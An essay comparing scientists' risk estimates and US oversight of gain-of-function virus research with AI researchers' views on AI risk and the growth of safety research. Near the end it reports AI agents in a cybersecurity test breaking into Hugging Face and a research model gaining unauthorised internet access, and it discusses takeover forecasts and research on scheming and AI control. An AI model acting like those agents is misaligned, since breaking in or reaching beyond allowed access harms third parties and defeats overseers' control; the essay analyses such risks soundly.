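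In January 2012 the leaders of both teams and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important but wanted time for public discussion. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. The voluntary pause was quick to arrange because it needed no law, but the same researchers decided when to stop and restart.

The second pause followed accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research. In 2014 US government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, contaminated a milder bird flu sample with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and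 adopted a new policy.

By then the scientists had split into two camps. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risk quantitatively. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that nobody could weigh its risks and benefits accurately because its results were hard to predict.

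### Three estimates of the same risk

The best-known estimates all use a short chain of probabilities. For one laboratory working for one year,

expected deaths = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that this starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used accident records to estimate how often laboratory workers become infected. US laboratories that handled especially dangerous agents reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models gave a 5–60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that spread around the world. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per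 laboratory-year.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population. At those rates, in a population of about seven billion, a virus that killed between 1% and 60% of those infected would cause 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying by the estimated chance of such a pandemic per laboratory-year gives an expected toll of about 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths. The article put the upper figure at 1.4 million, slightly less than its inputs imply. The upper figure is calculated from the worst value at every step, so it is best read as an extreme.

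Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the records covered ordinary laboratories and did not account for the extra safeguards in his laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. He estimated that, with those safeguards, the laboratory would have less than one infection per million years, and that an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

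Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at an arms control organization, then estimated the expected deaths from this work in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015). Klotz assumed, for the sake of argument, that Fouchier's figure for infections was right, a one-in-a-million chance per laboratory per year. If 30 laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be about 0.03%. Klotz put the chance that an infection would start a pandemic at 10%, and the deaths in a pandemic at 140 million. Multiplying the three figures gives 4,200 expected deaths over 300 laboratory-years, or 14 per laboratory-year.

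| Per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% | Under 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5–60% | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.01–0.1% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million to 1.6 billion | No figure | 140 million |
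| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.6 million | No figure | 14 |

Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with 14 expected deaths a year. In NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), Klotz complained that Fouchier's published response had not addressed this calculation. Fouchier could have answered that the calculation left out the safeguards against an infection spreading. With Fouchier's figures for spread and Klotz's figure of 140 million deaths, the expected toll is at most one death per 240 laboratory-years.

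### Which assumptions produce the gap

Fouchier's estimate of the chance that an infection happens and spreads is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Eight assumptions account for the difference:

| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so the rate for viruses is below one in the same period | 4 |
| Ten people have access to the laboratory, against an average of about 34 in the US records | 3.4 |
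| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent most accidents | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure prevent 80% of the rest | 5 |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off much less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine reduces a worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well between people | 2 |

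The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is weak evidence that the risk is much lower than the 0.2% Fouchier was trying to replace. If an event has not happened in N trials, a standard rule of thumb is that its true rate could still be as high as 3/N, which here is 0.15%. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) made this point in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* and added that many infections go unreported. They also objected to counting everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, since some of those people spend little time there. The one set of records that counted hours worked, from a US government institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per hundred full-time workers per year.

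Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the tenfold benefit of the cabinets and training. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the figure arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They also suspected double counting, because workers in the original records often had vaccines and drugs too.

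A more basic problem is that several safeguards depend on someone noticing the accident. Suppose staff miss one in ten of the exposures that could cause an infection, so nobody gives those workers a drug or orders quarantine. Drugs and quarantine together would then reduce the risk about 10-fold, not 500-fold, however well they worked in the other nine cases. A laboratory's safeguards also can't protect people in other laboratories that receive its material. In all three incidents that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in 2014, staff sent material out of a high-containment laboratory, wrongly believing that it was harmless or uncontaminated.

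Fouchier was probably right that the Erasmus laboratory was safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should account for its safeguards. But the chance that at least one of the eight assumptions is badly wrong is much higher than one in 33 billion. Fouchier knew far more than the critics about the laboratory's equipment and procedures, but that knowledge was less useful for estimating how often people fail to notice their own mistakes, which requires records from many laboratories.

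### What the commissioned assessment resolved

The US government hired a private company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits during the funding pause. Its study took eight months and ran to about a thousand pages. Casagrande (2016), who led the project, presented the results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

Gryphon mainly estimated how much an experiment would add to the risk of working with the natural virus. This avoided much of the uncertainty, because the unknown rate of spills cancels out when comparing two strains if workers spill both equally often. In one example, a modified seasonal influenza strain was two to three times as likely to escape local control and might cause ten times as many deaths worldwide, so the risk was 20 to 30 times as high.

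This method couldn't show whether the baseline risk was large or small. Most laboratory accidents start with human error. Gryphon found almost no data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, apart from some on animal bites, so it borrowed error rates from other industries. Casagrande said the lack of data had prevented a rigorous estimate of absolute risk, and recommended investing at least as much in studying human error in biology laboratories as other hazardous industries do.

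*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes a rough guess from the draft report. Gryphon knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza. It assumed that three had gone unreported, and calculated that such laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Over fifty years, that is a chance of about 1% to 6%, which would make it a mid-range risk. But the estimate depends on three infections that may never have happened, and it mostly covers ordinary influenza research.

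From Gryphon's numbers, Klotz calculated 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year for enhanced bird flu. This is close to the earlier figure of 14 only by coincidence, because the new calculation used a chance of infection 45 times higher and a chance 25 times lower that the infection would start a pandemic. Klotz also thought Gryphon had underestimated the chance of a pandemic by a factor of about 50, because Gryphon assumed that an infection had to cause a local outbreak first.

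Gryphon also had no agreed level of acceptable risk to compare its results with. It found that most modifications would leave a strain less dangerous than the worst natural pandemic strain, which laboratories were still allowed to study. Casagrande asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on the modified strains while paying for work on the natural one, and thought much of the dispute came from different ideas about how much risk is acceptable.

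### The case for doing the research

Defenders such as Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall argue that these experiments have produced important information available from no other source, as well as findings that help manufacturers grow virus strains for vaccines. Gryphon agreed that several kinds of influenza and coronavirus research had critical benefits. The CDC used genetic markers from the ferret studies to assess wild viruses, and sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the markers there. Fouchier pointed out that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, and argued that the next one was far more likely to come from animals than from a laboratory.

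The expected-loss view allows these benefits to be compared with the risk. If natural influenza pandemics kill a million people every 30 years, they cause an average of about 33,000 deaths a year. If 30 laboratories each cause 14 expected deaths a year, or 420 in total, the research would have to prevent more than 1.3% of natural pandemic deaths to do more good than harm, which is conceivable. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 2,000 deaths per laboratory, the total is 60,000 a year, and even preventing every death from natural influenza pandemics would not be enough.

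Lipsitch and Inglesby compared two research portfolios, one that included gain-of-function experiments and one that instead spent the same money on safer influenza research, vaccines or surveillance. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) gives an ethical reason for this comparison. The Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people, allows risk to human life only if no safer method would bring the same benefit.

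The benefits for surveillance are also uncertain. No one has identified a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic began, and the strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning markers. In 2011 Fouchier called the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he was defending the work by arguing that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that, if so, the work's benefit would be lower as well as its risk. If only a quarter of the ferret strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four alarms based on those strains would be false.

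### Rules from 2017 to 2024

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a new review system. A panel above the funding agency now had to review any proposed experiment expected to create a pathogen that would probably both spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. For the experiment to be funded, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, so that scientists would not create a danger that nature was unlikely to produce.

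The department reviewed only four proposals under this system. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of the third and rejected the fourth. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was not being reviewed.

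NIH officials first had to decide whether a project met the definition. They decided that the rules did not cover bat coronavirus research they funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics disputed that decision after COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan. According to NIH, the viruses in the project were too different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. No definitive evidence yet shows whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals.

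In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch had already asked the government to publish its reviews before the experiments began. A policy issued in May 2024 covered more studies than before, though fewer than the government had first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it would give the public too little information. Another weakness, which Epstein noticed, was that the policy no longer required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic.

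### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a stricter policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while several other experts worried that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk work.

The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) published in July, bans federal funding for work that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Unlike earlier rules, the policy applies to all biological agents. Research that only might produce a banned outcome needs review by a single independent body, which must report publicly each year on its recommendations.

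Researchers still make the first judgement. They must declare in writing whether their work might fall under the policy, and they help write the risk assessment that the review body uses. The body may audit up to 25% of negative declarations a year, but the policy sets no minimum. At the maximum rate, someone who made one false declaration a year would have a 68% chance of being audited within four years. A researcher who makes a false declaration can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

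Work is banned or reviewable depending on whether a bad outcome is a "substantial risk" or just possible, and the policy gives no number for either. Officials must also weigh possible medical benefits when they judge the harm. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same experiment for the same reasons Fouchier and Lipsitch disagreed in 2015.

The policy largely excludes privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report private work of this kind once a year, but laboratories without federal money are only encouraged to set up similar oversight. A group of agencies will consider further controls, and a full ban would need legislation. The policy also permits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organization that the government considers a concern.

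Reactions were mixed even among people who wanted tighter rules. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The 2025 suspension shows why the society was worried. As of September 2026, 40 projects were still on hold, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

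The government gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities and other institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would remain on hold until it had established its own requirements. A long delay would therefore keep even low-risk projects on hold without anyone having judged them too dangerous.

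### An early warning about mirror organisms

Scientists can also warn about a danger in their own field before anyone has created it. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread because few natural predators could consume them. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers not try to make them, and that funders not support the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

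Some of these scientists, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been interested in making mirror cells. The scientists gave no numerical probability and were not responding to an accident. About 19 months later, the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban, whereas the advisory board's 2007 proposal on pathogen research had taken almost five years to lead to any policy.

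Mirror-life researchers probably found it easier to warn against their own work because they had less to lose. Nobody had built a mirror bacterium, and few careers or laboratories depended on making one. Researchers could also keep studying individual mirror molecules, which have possible uses in medicine. Influenza researchers, by contrast, had grants, specialized laboratories and finished experiments to defend. Even after the mirror-life warning, scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage, according to Huxiu's article.

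### What moved policy

Events mostly determined when the US government acted. The first rules followed the influenza papers, the 2014 funding pause followed laboratory accidents, and the 2024 policy followed COVID-19. The 2014 accidents provided evidence about human error but little new information about experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate in December 2014, two months after the pause began, so the estimate can't have caused the pause.

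Risk estimates had more influence on what the government studied than on how strict its rules were. Calls for a quantitative assessment helped lead to the Gryphon report, which the advisory board used in its recommendations for the 2017 rules. But none of the policies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and Gryphon had said it could not estimate the absolute risk well. When the 2025 order replaced the existing system, no new estimate could explain the change. The change of president and the argument about COVID-19's origin are more plausible causes. Politics therefore seems to have affected the strictness of the latest rules more than estimates did, though the mirror-organism clause came from scientists' advice.

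### What accident data could settle

With better records, researchers could test the high estimates quite quickly. If the true infection rate were 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in 1,500 laboratory-years would be only 5%. The US records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used covered an average of 292 laboratories a year, so a similar group would provide enough data in about five years. Those records would have to separate containment levels and types of pathogen. Laboratories would also need to test workers' blood regularly, because a mild infection can look like an ordinary cold.

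Records of this kind could never confirm Fouchier's estimate. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million laboratory-years without an infection, or more than 10,000 years at 292 laboratories. Researchers could instead test Fouchier's assumptions. One is that quarantine cuts the risk 100-fold, which would require staff to notice at least 99% of the exposures that matter. Cameras, blood tests and simulated accidents could reveal exposures that staff had missed. The assumption would be reasonable if staff had noticed all of the first 300 exposures, but wrong by about a factor of ten if they had missed 30.

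A draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August would help collect some of this information. Current NIH biosafety rules cover work with genetically altered material. The draft would extend them to other hazardous biological research and require institutions to report every incident at the two highest containment levels, including possible exposures, on a standard form. To calculate accident rates, researchers would also need to know how many hours people worked. Insurers would need the same figures to set a fair price if governments made laboratories insure against accidents.

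Accident data won't show how deadly an untested virus would be in people. They also won't show how much risk is acceptable, though better evidence about the benefits would help with that. Before each influenza season, virologists could record two lists of the animal strains they consider most dangerous, one made with the results of the ferret studies and one without. If the first list were no better at predicting which strains infect people, defenders of the research would lose one of their main arguments for taking the risk.

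## How much AI research goes to alignment and what increased it

Like the virologists who alter influenza, AI researchers estimate a danger that their own work may create, but many of them readily call it serious. In a large 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. That year, 1.5% of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences were about safety, and by 2026 the share was 8.3%. These figures leave open whether the field does too little and whether researchers' estimates of the risk affect what they work on.

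### What researchers say about the risk

The 5% figure comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (about 15%) responded. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

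Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%, and it was also 5% when the question covered only the next hundred years. When the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause, the median rose to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The median may have been higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

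Grace and colleagues also found that 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. When asked about a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other AI problems. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many researchers may therefore think alignment matters but see no reason to switch to it now.

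In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In summer 2024 they asked researchers who had recently published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% alignment or control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) were more common. Adding answers about advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears to those on existential risk and alignment would bring the total to at most 12%.

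The two surveys are consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about misinformation, which is already common, and researchers were asked for only one worry in the open question. But someone who multiplied probability by harm would usually put a 5% chance of extinction first. Most researchers therefore either don't weigh their worries that way or don't fully believe the probability they give when asked.

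*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers, to find the beliefs behind this disagreement. The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could turn off if it misbehaved, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to 77% of respondents, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth held both views.

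The least concerned respondents also knew least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. Field concludes that clearer explanations would help. But respondents may instead have learned about safety research because they were worried. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field belonged to.

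### How the sample and the wording change the answer

The largest differences between surveys seem to come from who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who attend such a talk are likely to be worried already, but the gap may also reflect that the Harvard survey took place more than two years later and gave people ranges to choose from.

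In February 2026, organizers polled people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, with a range of 5% to 95%. People who thought the risk was negligible would be unlikely to work in the field. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

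Selection could also affect the 2023 survey, which critics attacked in pieces such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Of respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If everyone who didn't respond would have given a lower figure, only about 9% of invitees would hold that view. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, gives good reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%.

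AI Impacts compares its survey's 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. The two figures for the UCL survey measure different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

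Estimates of AI risk also depend on the threshold for harm. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, their median forecast by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a threshold between these two, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years.

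| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar because people can't control AI | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, rapid progress | 10% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
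| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% |

Some prominent researchers now rate the risk from AI too high to count as mid-range. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling events in a way nobody could stop, and he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

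Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026), and the chance within three years at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). If both figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years. Other researchers who have worked at leading AI companies have given estimates from over 10% to 70%, though with different time limits and conditions (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

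At the other extreme, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is below the mid-range. Part of this gap comes from definitions, since takeover and extinction are different outcomes. But most survey medians for extreme outcomes are between 1% and 30%, so "mid-range" is still a fair description of typical expert opinion, though not of the most strongly held opinions.

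### How many papers are about safety

The most detailed count of safety papers covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
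|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall and safety's share of those papers rose 25-fold.

These figures are close to Silva's, which were 1.5% for 2023 and 6.4% for 2025 across ten conferences. The agreement is encouraging, but both counts used language models that read only titles and abstracts, so they may make the same mistakes. The 2019 share was too low for the model to have wrongly labelled even 1% of that year's ordinary papers as safety. But its error rate may have risen since, because researchers now use words like "alignment" and "safe" for routine work on chatbots. The compilers refined their instructions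 to the model but don't report an error rate from a hand-checked sample.

Safety papers are spread unevenly across topics. The compilers found 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on robustness to adversarial inputs, 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and 199 on safeguards. These five topics account for 81% of safety papers. Another 164 papers were about scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check directly. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, or one in every 1,640 papers the conferences accepted. Nine were about AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. Five were about "model organisms", AI systems that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it.

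Papers on oversight, monitoring, scheming, control and model organisms numbered 265, or 11% of the safety total. If that proportion held in 2026, they made up about 0.9% of accepted papers. The real effort is probably larger, since the count leaves out company reports, workshop papers and online posts, where researchers publish much of this work.

Georgetown's data project, ETO, uses a definition of AI safety that also includes fairness and explainability. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, and that yearly output more than quadrupled. In ETO's newer data, output grew 66% in the United States and 365% in China from 2019 to 2024. The ten companies with the most articles include Bosch, which makes car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO's count therefore measures general work on making AI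 dependable more than work on preventing loss of control. It also shows that thousands of researchers worked on safety in this broad sense before ChatGPT appeared.

### People and money

The number of people working full time on AI safety has grown more slowly than the number of papers. One estimate put it at 400 in 2022, with 300 in technical research, and at 1,100 in 2025, with about 600 in technical research. The other 500 in 2025 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The 600 technical researchers equal about 0.4% of the 165,226 people O'Donovan and colleagues found had written AI papers between 2020 and early 2024, though many of those people work on AI only part of the time.

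The estimate is rough. Its compiler searched for safety organizations and guessed how many people in each worked on the subject. The technical list has only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and it includes one small organization twice. An academic safety researcher objected that the estimate leaves out people at organizations that don't describe themselves as working on safety. A member of a Cambridge centre, which was listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

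Public records of individual grants add up to about $764 million from 2005 to mid-2026, including $335 million since the start of 2024. The recent funding averages about $134 million a year, close to what NASA spent on planetary defence in 2023. Since about 2023, governments have provided more of the money than philanthropists. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million of the total and ARIA for $74 million. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

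These totals exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety research, which may be larger than all the grants. They also omit some donations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reported giving $81.7 million to technical safety in 2021, more than all the individual grants on record for 2020 and 2021 combined.

### What increased the numbers

Safety research grew without a broad rise in worry among researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more barely changed, from 68% to 70%. Most of the rise in that share since 2016 therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while most of the growth in papers came afterwards. A minority could still have become more worried and switched to safety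 research without changing the survey results much.

Philanthropic funding for safety research grew before the research did, so it may have contributed to the increase. Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, including $30 million to OpenAI. But safety still made up only 0.7% of conference papers in 2021. The donations may have helped train researchers who published later, or the later growth may have had another cause.

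Acknowledgements and author affiliations help show how much of the growth came from safety organizations and their funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had such a link. Linked papers account for only about 15% of the growth between those years, or a little more after allowing for missed affiliations. Interpretability has grown quickly, although only about $1 million in grants is recorded specifically for it. The share of safety papers also kept rising after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, which ended a fund that had recently given AI safety roughly $32 million.

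Philanthropy may still have had a large indirect effect. Small donor-funded groups developed some of the ideas and tests that other researchers now use, and a student can take up a topic from a paper without receiving a grant. A count of acknowledgements can't measure that influence, but it does show that most new papers came from researchers with no visible connection to the organizations safety donors usually fund.

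The timing fits chatbots better. Safety's share rose only from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.5% in 2023, but many of the 2023 papers were finished before researchers had much time to study ChatGPT. The share then rose to 4.2% in 2024. Chatbots gave researchers something to test, and red-teaming them requires little equipment. Models that anyone could download also let university groups examine how such systems work internally. But governments founded safety institutes in 2023, and student numbers and company budgets were changing too, so timing alone can't show how much of the growth chatbots caused.

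Commercial value helps explain which topics grew. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that ignores instructions, insults customers or helps criminals, so it has good reason to pay for alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards. Preprints related to training on human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became standard. Work that matters mainly if a system is scheming has less immediate commercial value and appears in far fewer papers, but it is also newer and harder to test, so commercial value can't be the whole explanation.

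The incidents of 2026 came too late to affect the papers in the count. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Months before the break-in, researchers had already submitted their papers to the two 2026 conferences in the count. NeurIPS papers are normally due in May, so this year's conference can't show much effect either.

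The incidents affected what companies did, since OpenAI stopped training in response to one of them. Their effect on research is still unknown. If they affect it as COVID-19 seems to have done, papers on the topics they made urgent should multiply within a year or two. The count included only 107 papers on monitoring, control and multi-agent safety, so even a small shift toward these topics would be visible. Such a shift might also draw researchers away from dangers that haven't yet caused an incident.

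### Whether the share is too low

Posner's test, corrected for addressability, gives a rough guide to whether safety research gets too little money. Suppose the world, including companies, spends $500 million a year on safety research for ten years, and an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the expected loss is $5 trillion, and the $5 billion total would be enough only if doubling it removed less than about 0.07% of the risk. At the superforecasters' probability of 0.38%, that threshold rises to about 0.9%.

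Someone who thinks twice as much research would remove a hundredth of the risk should therefore want to spend more, even using the superforecasters' estimate. The annual figure is a guess, but the conclusion at 5% would hold even if the figure were ten times higher. Addressability, which nobody has measured, is the bigger uncertainty. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That could mean more of the same work would achieve little, or that researchers should try a wider range of approaches.

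Critics also object that much of what people count as safety research makes AI products better. Training on human feedback, for example, made systems more obedient and chatbots much more useful to the public. If a company would have paid for the work anyway, a donor who funds it adds little. Better-behaved systems also sell better, which can attract money to develop more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

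Safety work done for commercial reasons is still useful. A safeguard that stops a system from helping with a biological attack prevents the same harm whether or not the company wanted to protect its sales. But because of these commercial motives, safety's 8.3% share overstates how much effort depends on concern about catastrophe. A better test of neglect is how much research goes to work that would reduce the risk but that companies have little reason to fund. The topics most directly concerned with losing control of AI make up about 0.9% of papers, so they look much more neglected than safety as a whole, although companies benefit from some oversight and monitoring too.

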